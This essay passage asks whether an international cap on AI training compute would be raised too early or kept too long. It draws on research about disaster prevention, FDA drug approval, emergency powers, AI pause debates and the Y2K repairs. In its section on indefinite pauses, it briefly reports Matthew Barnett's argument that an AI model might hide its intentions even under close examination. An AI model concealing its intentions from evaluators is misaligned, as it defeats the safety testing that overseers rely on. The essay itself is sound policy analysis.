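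Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters are not the obstacle to prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention.

They also asked each respondent to imagine a governor seeking re-election. In one version the governor had increased spending on prevention, which meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, and in another the governor had declined to. A second pair of versions described the same choice about relief spending. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points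 for relief.

Because survey answers have no real consequences, Gilens and colleagues also looked at votes. They found eleven general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve a measure solely about disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with about 75 percent of all general-election referendums referred by state legislatures over a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures may have held these votes when they expected to win, but the results do not suggest that voters are hostile to prevention.

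Healy and Malhotra's results are compatible with these findings if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Every respondent was shown the imaginary governor's record, whereas few real voters could say what their president had spent on levees. Officials may also misjudge the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues' account of this work, state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, which would give legislators little reason to advertise prevention.

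A compute cap would be less obscure than a levee, because it would be a treaty between great powers. But Gilens and colleagues defined prevention for their respondents as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", and people agree that floods happen. They would disagree about whether there was a disaster for a cap to prevent. Hartmann (2023) proposes in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?* that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but are less confident that preparedness will work. If so, supporters of a cap would need something like Bechtel and Mannino's figures for Katrina, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate them.

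Support may also weaken as a danger recedes. Gilens and colleagues repeated their main questions in 2023, when people were thinking less about COVID-19. Respondents still put prevention ahead of relief, but support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for relief.

### How elections can produce too little prevention

Governments can neglect prevention even when voters are sensible. In *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, Mani and Mukand (2007) tried to explain why India has been so good at preventing famine but so poor at preventing everyday malnutrition, which kills many more people. In their model, a government divides its effort between two public goods. The result for each good is the sum of the government's competence, its effort on that good and luck. Voters want to re-elect a competent government, but they see only the results,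 so they use those to estimate its competence.

Luck affects some results more than others. A famine is obvious and easy to blame on the government, while malnutrition is hard to observe and has many causes. Voters sensibly give more weight to more informative results. Each result's weight is its precision (one divided by the variance of the luck in it) divided by the total precision of everything voters know.

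Suppose luck has a variance of 1 for famine and 4 for malnutrition, and voters' initial uncertainty about the government's competence has a variance of 1. The precisions (1 divided by each variance) are then 1, 0.25 and 1, which sum to 2.25. A unit of effort against famine raises the government's apparent competence by 1 / 2.25, or 0.44, and a unit against malnutrition raises it by 0.25 / 2.25, or 0.11. If the burden of effort on each problem rises with the square of that effort, the government will put four times as much effort into famine as into malnutrition.

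The government's choice does not depend on how much voters care about each problem. Even if they cared only about malnutrition, it would still favour tackling famine. Voters expect this and allow for it, but a government that behaved differently would look less competent than its rivals. Mani and Mukand find that more political competition makes governments work harder overall and can widen the gap between visible and less visible goods. In an extension of the model, the gap narrows again once a country is democratic enough.

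A cap below the danger point is an extreme case because no catastrophe happens whether the government is wise or merely lucky. Voters therefore learn nothing about its competence, and it gains nothing by keeping the cap. But Indian governments take famine prevention seriously because failure would be conspicuous and voters would know whom to blame. Fear of blame could protect a cap in the same way, provided that leaders believed a catastrophe was possible while they were in office and that voters would survive to punish them.

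Voters' distrust of politicians is a second reason prevention can be neglected. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model elections in which voters don't know politicians' motives. Fully rational voters in the model can be certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention and still re-elect them at very high rates. In the same equilibrium, they would punish an incumbent who spent more.

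A simplified example with invented numbers shows how voters can end up punishing necessary prevention. Suppose that 80 percent of politicians are honest and 20 percent are corrupt. Honest politicians propose a large prevention programme only when it is needed, which is 30 percent of the time. Corrupt ones always propose one because they can steal from it. Voters cannot tell whether the programme is needed. When they see one, the chance that its sponsor is corrupt is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45 percent. A randomly chosen challenger has only a 20 percent chance of being corrupt, so voters replace the incumbent. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs learn to avoid large programmes, even necessary ones. A large programme then becomes an even stronger sign of corruption, and an incumbent who neglects prevention is less likely to be corrupt than the challenger.

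This kind of suspicion does seem to affect behaviour. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment with students in groups of five, in which trust eroded when voters knew that leaders could profit personally from the policies they supported. Gilens and colleagues' respondents, however, did not consider the risk of corruption a compelling reason to prefer relief.

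It is unclear whether distrust of politicians would weaken a compute cap or help to preserve it. Leaders would have little money to steal, but voters might suspect them of using the cap to protect established companies from competitors. Once the cap was in force, however, voters might suspect a leader who proposed raising it of doing AI developers a favour, and that distrust could help to keep the cap at its existing level.

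### Learning from good luck

Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *The Problem of Prevention* that good experiences can lead even rational people to take too little care when nobody understands the true risk of a disaster well.

Rare events are especially hard to learn about from experience. In an experiment published in 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues asked people to choose between two options. Some participants read the odds. Others had to learn them by pressing two buttons that each showed a sample outcome, as many times as they liked before choosing. One problem, which resembled a decision about whether to pay for prevention, offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the risk, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by sampling. Small samples explain part of the difference, since someone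 who tries the risky button seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss.

Under a compute cap, people's only experience of training without one would be the few years before it took effect, when developers trained very large models and no catastrophe followed. Hertwig's result suggests that those years would reassure people too much.

Near misses reveal a danger without doing the damage, but Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people often learn the wrong lesson from them. They asked business students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors to judge a fictional manager of a spacecraft project who had taken shortcuts. Only the ending of the story varied. When the mission had a serious fault but survived by luck, people rated the manager almost as highly as when nothing went wrong, and much more highly than when the mission failed. In further experiments,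 people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not, although the odds were the same.

In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that the effect reversed when people saw the event as a disaster that almost happened instead of one that the system had avoided. If inspectors found and contained a dangerous ability in a model just below the cap, governments could treat the episode either as a warning or as proof that they could manage stronger models. Supporters and opponents of raising the cap would both have an interest in how the public first heard about it.

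### From voters to treaty officials

Diplomats and technical staff would do most of the work of revising an international cap, and these studies of voters provide little direct evidence about them. Diplomats take their instructions from governments, only some of which face competitive elections. In Mani and Mukand's model, a government that faces no election has no electoral reason to favour visible goods, or to work hard at anything. The Chinese government might resist popular impatience with a cap more easily than the American government could, but it would still have its own ambitions for AI.

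American leaders might feel electoral pressure to raise the cap even if few voters had an opinion about it. In Healy and Malhotra's data, growth in local incomes helped the president's party. A president who expected a higher cap to speed up growth before the next election would therefore have a reason to seek one. The pressure would be weak if the gains came later or went to a few companies.

The lobbying explanation applies most easily to a treaty because it doesn't depend on anyone misunderstanding the past. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officeholders may respond more to small, vocal groups than to the public as a whole. Disaster victims are such a group, while the people a levee protects are scattered and often don't know that it protects them. Under a compute cap, AI developers and chip makers would be the vocal group.

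Press coverage can make officials more willing to fund prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that would need a substantial tax increase. But the experiment concerned a failure that had already happened, and supporters of a cap would usually have no failure to publicise.

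Technical staff have different incentives from politicians. They do not stand for election, so economic growth would not win them votes, and they could expect blame if they approved an increase that ended badly. Fear of such blame is one reason drug regulators tend to err towards caution. But expertise would not necessarily stop technical staff from misreading a lucky escape, since NASA staff and contractors were among the people who judged the manager in Dillon and Tinsley's study.

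The staff who enforce a cap also depend on politicians for money. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding firefighting grants that mostly concerned terrorism, fell from $1.41 per person before the 1988 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, while relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18. Pandemic budgets have also shrunk between outbreaks. A compute cap needs inspectors, chip monitoring and researchers who can test permitted models, and cutting their funding would attract less attention than a vote to raise the cap. A government could therefore weaken enforcement without proposing to change the treaty.

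## Hidden costs, and restrictions that outlast their need

The argument's second premise, that the costs of a cap are visible, holds for cancelled training runs and idle data centres but not for treatments that a stronger model would have helped someone discover. When patients die without such a treatment, their families will blame the disease and have no reason to think of a treaty. People might therefore be more likely to keep a cap too long than to raise it too soon.

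### Seen and unseen costs

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat drew this distinction in *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, a pamphlet he published in July 1850. In his best-known example, a boy breaks a window, and onlookers console his father by saying that breakages keep glaziers in work. They see the glazier's fee but not the shoes the father would have bought with the money, or the shoemaker who loses the sale. Bastiat held that the only difference between a good economist and a bad one is that the good one also considers effects that must be foreseen.

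A treatment that a cap had prevented would be even harder to notice than the missing shoes, because the father knew he wanted shoes, while nobody could say what the treatment was or whom it would have cured.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates how large such unseen costs might be. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by defeating disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, they can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

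Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, so he leaves out the loss of all future generations. When he assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile, though usually less than ten years. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to the paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls its accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. The estimate also depends on what superintelligence would do for medicine, which is as hard to check as the danger. Everyone can see the 170,000 deaths, but no one could show that a cap was responsible for any of them, so the deaths would put little pressure on a government to raise it.

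### Drug approval

Drug regulation is the strongest counterexample to the idea that governments relax precautions whose benefits they cannot see. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps harmful drugs off the market, and the patients those drugs would have injured never find out. If governments always relaxed such precautions, Congress should have weakened the FDA's standards. Instead, economists and doctors have complained for decades that the standards are too strict.

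Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), describes how US drug law became stricter after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market. But doctors had already received 2.5 million tablets for loosely run trials, and ten of the American women who took them had babies with deformities. In 1962 Congress began requiring evidence from controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages to the FDA for a drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for another in 1968.

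FDA officials had good reason to be cautious. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, said that Congress had held so many hearings criticising approvals that his staff could not count them, and that they could not find one about a failure to approve a drug. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify in front of cameras, but people who die waiting for a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard", in the words of *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education.

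The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the new law in 1973. He reasoned that if advertising had been persuading doctors to prescribe useless drugs, demand for a new drug would have fallen over its first four years as doctors learned that it didn't work. Demand hardly fell, so he concluded that the law had prevented little waste, worth about $100 million a year. He also found that companies introduced fewer new drugs after 1962 and that doctors received less information about them, and he valued these losses at $300 million to $400 million a year. He put the cost of weaker competition at another $50 million, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year. He was much less sure about safety, but he suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster medical advances.

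FDA officials told a Senate subcommittee that the decline in new drugs had started before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline, and replied that the FDA's list of important drugs was highly subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected more convincingly that doctors' choices are a poor measure of a drug's value. Peltzman's method assumes that doctors find out within four years that a drug is useless, but, as Seidman points out, they generally learn little from their own experience without large controlled trials. If doctors could not tell, demand for useless drugs would have held up too, and Peltzman would have underestimated the law's benefits.

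Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman refused, explaining that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate included drugs that companies had never developed because of the law, so nobody could have named them.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, had more success with the FDA because he could discuss particular drugs. He compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from greater caution. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier assurance that Americans were missing nothing. But one of the British drugs that critics had cited, the heart drug practolol, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. An economist working for a government review panel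 concluded that the evidence did not allow a firm judgement about the law's overall effect on consumers.

Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that people waiting for an approved drug often use treatments outside the FDA's control, which may be unsafe or useless. He also finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Victims of delay were unusually visible in that case because governments published daily death counts.

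### Estimates by disease

Newer research suggests that the FDA's usual standard is too strict for some diseases and too loose for others. The standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial. A stricter standard would let through fewer ineffective drugs but reject more good ones. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the standard that would do patients the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used national figures on deaths and disability to score the harm each disease does to a patient, from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They scored an ineffective drug at 0.07 for its side effects.

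These scores imply a rule for deciding whether to approve a drug after a trial. Suppose p is the probability that a drug for pancreatic cancer works. Rejecting it has an expected harm of p × 0.71, and approving it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × 0.07, so approval is better if p is above about 9 percent. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 58 percent. The table applies the rule to six of the diseases and gives the best standard that Montazerhodjat and Lo found for each.

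| Disease | Harm score | Approve if the chance that the drug works is above | Best chance of passing for a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 41% | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

The best standard was looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for five. In the published version of the paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best standard at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

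The 2015 calculation assumes that every drug has an even chance of working before its trial. If most candidates fail, the best standards would be stricter than the calculation suggests. It also scores every drug's side effects the same, although some drugs are far more toxic than others. And the FDA applies its standard less rigidly than the comparison implies. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, the agency already accepts a higher risk of failure in drugs for patients with few other options. But it still pays close attention to the error it gets blamed for, which is approving drugs that don't work. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach to trial design in the agency's new guidance is to control the rate at which useless drugs pass.

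If fear of blame were the whole explanation, the standard would be too strict for every disease. The results for diabetes and prostate cancer suggest that part of the problem is using one number for very different cases. A compute cap could have the same problem. Unless the treaty made exemptions, the cap would treat a model that predicts protein shapes the same way as a general model that can carry out cyberattacks.

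### Which victims people can identify

Seidman's explanation for the caution over drugs also predicts when governments will be too lax. Officials tend to avoid whichever mistake has victims the public can identify and blame them for harming. When an approved drug injures people, the victims are identifiable and their lawyers can trace the injury to a particular decision. People harmed by delay are harder to identify, and their injuries are harder to trace. But Seidman points out that society will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner and comparatively little, per life saved, on making mines safer. The miners whom better safety rules would save can't be identified either, so the same bias leads to too little protection.

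Raising a compute cap too far could harm a huge number of people, and everyone would know which governments had agreed to it. Leaders who took that possibility seriously should be even more cautious than drug regulators. But the FDA's critics in Congress could point to real injuries, and thalidomide had shown the public what a bad drug could do. Governments that adopted a cap purely as a precaution would have no comparable disaster to remember, and the victims of a mistake would be hypothetical, like the people a safer mine would save.

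Companies that lost money under an overly strict cap would get less public sympathy than grieving families, though they could afford to lobby for years. An official who kept a needless cap would therefore face complaints from industry but probably little public anger.

### The hot stove effect

A restriction can also last too long because it stops anyone from learning that it is unnecessary. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, nor on a cold one. People and organisations repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly. They discover when they have overrated an option, because they keep choosing it, but if they underrate one, they stop choosing it and never find out.

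Suppose a new crop is as good as the old one on average, but each year it does either one unit better or one unit worse, with equal probability. Half the farmers who try it have a bad first year, drop it and go on believing that it is one unit worse. The other half keep planting it and eventually learn that it is no different. The average farmer then underrates the new crop by half a unit, although each has reasoned sensibly from experience. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that some of this bias remains even if people only choose a doubtful option less often instead of giving it up.

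If governments capped training at 10^26 FLOP after an alarming accident, and 10^27 was safe, nobody would train a model at 10^27 and show that the cap was too low. This hot stove effect depends on fear that existed when the cap began, so it would do less to preserve a cap adopted after only uneventful years.

The bias might still be worth accepting, because governments that wrongly believed 10^27 FLOP was safe would discover their mistake through a catastrophe. Denrell and March find that people who adapt more slowly or remember past results less reliably are more willing to try risky and novel options, but also persist longer with bad ones. Bastiat wrote in the same essay that experience teaches effectively but brutally, and that he would rather learn from foresight where possible. Supporters of a cap would similarly have to use foresight to learn about the next increase, by testing permitted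 models and studying how their abilities grow.

### Emergency powers

The economic historian Robert Higgs predicts that governments will keep many of the restrictions they adopt in emergencies. His book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), as summarised by the economics website Econlib, attributed the growth of the American federal government in the twentieth century mainly to the two world wars and the Great Depression. Taxes, spending and regulation expanded in each crisis and shrank afterwards, but never to their earlier level, which Higgs called a ratchet effect.

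Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, explains how the ratchet works. In normal times, rival groups block one another's proposals. In a crisis, a frightened public demands that the government do something, and each group drops its objections to the others' plans in return for the others doing the same. The Patriot Act of 2001, for example, consisted mostly of measures the Justice Department had long wanted. When the crisis ends, some of the new agencies, laws and court precedents remain, and the public has become used to them.

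The COVID-19 pandemic offers only limited support for this prediction. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a study of the ratchet in American regulation, found that pandemic-related restrictions grew by 0.41 percent from 2019 to 2020 and by 0.72 percent from 2020 to 2021. But the figures end too early to show whether the rules outlasted the emergency, and governments eventually ended lockdowns and most mask mandates.

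Higgs's mechanism depends on people who gain from a measure and want to keep it. Farmers defend subsidies, and officials defend their agencies. A compute cap would have fewer defenders than a subsidy because its benefits would be spread across everyone. Inspectors might keep their jobs and monitoring powers even if governments raised the cap.

### Pauses that become indefinite

On 19 September 2023, Matthew Barnett posted *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* as part of a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good they can. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that had no fixed end date and delayed advanced AI by more than ten years.

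Barnett thought governments would tend to extend a temporary pause because developers could not prove that a new system was safe, since a model might hide its intentions even under close examination. He also expected chips to become cheaper and more plentiful during a pause, so developers could train far larger models as soon as it ended. Governments would foresee this jump and hesitate to end the pause, and the jump would grow the longer they waited.

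Barnett pointed to Germany's three-month freeze on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out. The example is weaker than it looks, because Germany had already legislated for a phase-out in 2002 and had only postponed it in 2010. He also cited moratoriums on human cloning, which have lasted, but listed several others that scientists and governments soon lifted, including the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research.

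Barnett himself doubted that the world could sustain a long pause without something like a world government. Any country that broke the agreement might become enormously rich, and falling costs would let more and more people do dangerous training. The two halves of his argument are compatible if the law stays in force while developers increasingly evade it. The world would then face many of the downsides of a cap without getting much protection.

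Supporters of a pause sometimes welcome the fact that regulators tend to be too strict. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), an overview of the debate, mentions their argument that regulation usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones. His example is that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, because the commission stopped anyone building reactors. In fact, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors that were already planned or under construction opened after 1975. Nuclear power still fits Seidman's pattern, because the public can identify the victims of a reactor accident, but nobody can say who died from coal smoke because a utility did not build a reactor.

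### When each forecast should hold

Whether a compute cap would last too long or not long enough probably depends most on how it began. If it followed an AI accident with many identifiable victims, officials would remember the disaster and would not want to be responsible for another. The cap would then resemble drug approval, and the hot stove effect would make it hard to correct if it was too strict. Without an accident, leaders would hear mainly from companies with visible losses, and it seems more likely that they would raise the cap too early. MIRI's draft treaty is meant for a cap adopted without an accident.

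The burden of proof could change either forecast. If raising the cap required proof of safety, and Barnett is right that nobody could provide it, the cap would last whether or not it was still needed. If keeping the cap required new evidence of danger, its supporters would face the problem that Ginsburg saw in renewing preclearance, and they could lose the cap while it was still needed.

The forecasts could also come true at different times. Fear after an accident would fade as the officials who had dealt with it retired, while companies would keep counting their losses. Governments might keep such a cap too strict in its early years, even after researchers had found ways to use more compute safely, then raise it too far a generation later because few people remembered why it existed.

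## Y2K: two readings of an uneventful date

Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to stop the Y2K ("year 2000") problem from causing computer failures on 1 January 2000, and very little failed. Many engineers concluded that the repairs had worked, while others thought there had never been much to repair. After quiet years under a compute cap, governments would likewise have to ask whether the cap had prevented harm or had never been needed. The question is easier to answer for Y2K, because engineers could test for the faults in advance and because countries and firms that did little to prepare can be compared with those that did more.

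### The fault and the repairs

In the 1960s computer memory was expensive, and programmers often kept data on punched cards with only 80 columns. They saved space by recording the year with two digits, so 1967 became 67. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council in the US, the habit became standard and outlasted the shortage of memory. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Martyn Thomas (2017) adds that programmers did not expect their work to be in use decades later. Thomas had a stake in the subject, having led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years and later audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic control service.

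The fault appeared when a program compared or subtracted dates from different centuries. A card terminal in 1997 might treat the expiry year 00 as earlier than 97 and reject a valid card. After the date change, payroll software at an opera house in Berlin read the year as 1900 and calculated that a child born in 1995 was 95 years old, so it denied the parents a family subsidy. Many personal computers had clocks that could not advance from 1999 to 2000, and some went back to 1 April 1980. The controllers that ran factory machinery contained similar clocks.

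Software often fails, but usually in one system at a time. Y2K worried engineers because it could stop many unrelated systems at once, and a failure in electricity or banking might spread to everyone who relied on it.

Organisations had to list and test every system they owned, then repair or replace the faulty ones. The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits in both programs and stored data. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept two digits but made the program treat 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019. That only postponed the problem until the window ran out. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that critical systems would work. Some suppliers took advantage by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy new models.

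Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but says the evidence for this is poor. National figures are uncertain too. The International Data Corporation, a market research firm, estimated American spending in 1999 alone at $34 billion, and the Australian economist John Quiggin has written that the total was hundreds of billions. Australia's official figure was A$12 billion, which Quiggin suspects was too high because the federal government was more systematic than most organisations and its own programme cost only A$544 million.

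### Tests and early failures

The best evidence that the faults were real comes from tests in which people set clocks forward. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its assembly plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility changed the date on a reactor's computers, expecting nothing unusual, and the computers shut the reactor down.

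The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4 percent of those, roughly three, had faults. That is about one in 250 of all those tested, far below the 15 percent failure rate for factories that a British government campaign had publicised. But Kraft could not know which three would fail without testing them all. If it could not be sure that a production line was cooking food properly, it would have had to stop the line and destroy the food.

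Some systems failed before 2000. Archives of IT, a British history project, describes a grocer who paid about $100,000 for a cash register system in 1995 and sued the supplier because cards ending in "00" could crash it for hours. In December 1999, thousands of British shops had trouble taking cards because their terminals checked dates four working days ahead and could not handle the new year. Retailers said they lost $5 million in sales.

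A related fault did more damage on 31 December 1996, when software at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. The plant shut down suddenly, which damaged its equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about it in time and switched to manual control, saving millions of dollars.

Thomas also reports that engineers found an error on BP's oil platforms, and that BP told his consultants this error justified its whole Y2K programme. This evidence is harder to weigh because it comes from people who sold the service. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the Californian research institute SRI, agreed that many critical systems would have failed without repairs, but he thought advising households to stock up on medicine and cash was overkill.

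These tests did not show how long the failures would have lasted or how much harm they would have done. Somebody could have opened the doors of the locked factory, for example.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin (2004) argued in *The Y2K scare* that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed. His main evidence was that countries and small businesses that did little had hardly any more trouble than those that spent heavily. He also thought that the quiet months of 1999 should have warned everyone that they were overspending. He had a stake too, as one of the few commentators in the Australian press who had called the danger exaggerated before 2000.

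Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to promote concern about Y2K, forecast that 35 percent of failures would happen in 1999, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent later in 2000. Many failures would come early because financial programs look ahead and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. Gartner's forecast implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of critical system failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

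His reasoning is stronger against forecasts of many disasters than against forecasts of a few. Suppose that critical failures occur independently and that ten were going to happen in total. On average 3.5 would fall in 1999, and the chance of seeing none that year would be e^(−3.5), or about 3 percent. If only two were going to happen, that chance would be about 50 percent. Repairs that engineers had already made also partly explain the quiet year. Equipment that used only the current date, like Chrysler's security system, might have shown no problem until January 1, 2000.

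Quiggin attributes the overspending to how organisations assign blame. A manager who proposed waiting would get little credit for saving money but could face a lawsuit if something broke. Paying for every check carried almost no risk, since everyone could credit the checks for an uneventful January. Drug regulators face similar incentives. Quiggin thinks the effect was strongest in English-speaking countries, where lawsuits play a larger part in deciding who pays for accidents.

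The management scholar Stuart Umpleby recounts that the manager of a large British Y2K project expected the effects to be small but did not tell senior executives, because the project needed their support. Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell services and partly because they thought nobody would act otherwise.

Afterwards, few officials wanted to know whether the money had been well spent. Australia's final report was 17 pages long, and the American one was about 30 without its appendices. Quiggin found no cost-benefit analysis in either.

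### The unprepared countries as a comparison group

Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. According to Quiggin, Eastern European countries did almost nothing to prepare. Taskforce 2000, a British business group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw some embassy staff from countries they thought unprepared. None of these countries suffered a serious breakdown.

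Countries that prepared less for Y2K than the United States and Britain would make a good comparison group if they had differed only in their preparations. But countries with fewer computers had less to lose. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that the oldest software was the most likely to contain the fault, so the countries that had modernised least should have suffered most.

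Italy did spend money, however, an estimated $2.5 billion in 1999 according to the International Data Corporation. That was about $97 per telephone line, compared with about $195 in the United States. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations helped set up, used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. Italy therefore shows what happened to a country that started late and, relative to its systems, spent about half as much as the United States in the final year. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the American spending may have achieved little.

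Unprepared countries also benefited from other people's repairs. International suppliers corrected their products for customers everywhere, and large companies checked the firms they traded with. Quiggin replies that this could not have protected unprepared countries if engineers really had needed to check every device. He also asks why Australia did not wait for other countries to do the work, as Italy did. That is a good argument against much of Australia's spending, but waiting would not have worked if every country had done it.

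Latecomers could also repair their systems cheaply. In 1996 experts put the cost of repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998. It fell to a few cents instead, because programmers had developed tools that found and corrected the errors automatically. A country that spent little in 1999 might therefore have repaired a great deal. This explanation fits Eastern Europe less well, since Quiggin says governments there made little or no extra effort in the second half of 1999.

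Finally, people may not have reported faults. In surveys before the date change, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard of almost none of them. Quiggin takes this as evidence that companies could fix faults as they appeared. Usually they could, but some faults gave a plausible wrong answer instead of stopping a machine. From January 2000, a laboratory computer system serving nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk learned too late that they should have had further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

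The comparison between prepared and unprepared countries is strong evidence against forecasts that the unprepared ones would collapse. It cannot show what would have happened if no country had repaired anything, because the unprepared countries depended partly on repairs made by the others.

### What one university found

In *The Millennium Bug*, Ross Anderson (1999), a computer security researcher at Cambridge, instead looked at individual faults and asked how much harm each would have done. He finished the paper on 11 December 1999, so he could not have fitted his conclusions to the outcome. He had doubted the most extreme predictions from the start, but he expected some large firms to miss the deadline. In 1996 he bought a secluded country house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because of the possibility of chaos. In July 1998 he told the university that there was perhaps a 5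 percent chance of serious national disruption and a 20 percent chance of no measurable damage to the economy.

Cambridge has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which run laboratories, treat patients and house students. Anderson thought they resembled a broad range of small and medium-sized businesses. Each was asked to list its systems and either test them or check with the supplier. None of the faults they found would have seriously disrupted the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. Staff could reset most computers by hand. A heart monitor would print the wrong date on its tape, but doctors interpreted the tape straight away. If an electronic door system failed, a locksmith could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour, and the same fix would presumably have worked at Chrysler.

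Anderson concluded that most of the preparation had been wasted and that small-business owners who did nothing had acted rationally. But manufacturers had already supplied fixes for the university's expensive equipment, such as its scanners, probably because they feared lawsuits. His survey therefore supports the value of the suppliers' repairs, while showing that customers gained little from searching for faults themselves. Hundreds of British hospitals and clinics had each written to the same manufacturers and received letters that lawyers had worded to promise nothing.

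Large organisations with old central systems were more vulnerable. In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank that was about to install accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before 2000, then shorter deposits, and finally ordinary accounts. The directors refused to change the plan, and the bank later had to spend a fortune on repairs. Anderson could not see how some banks would trade at all if such a system broke down.

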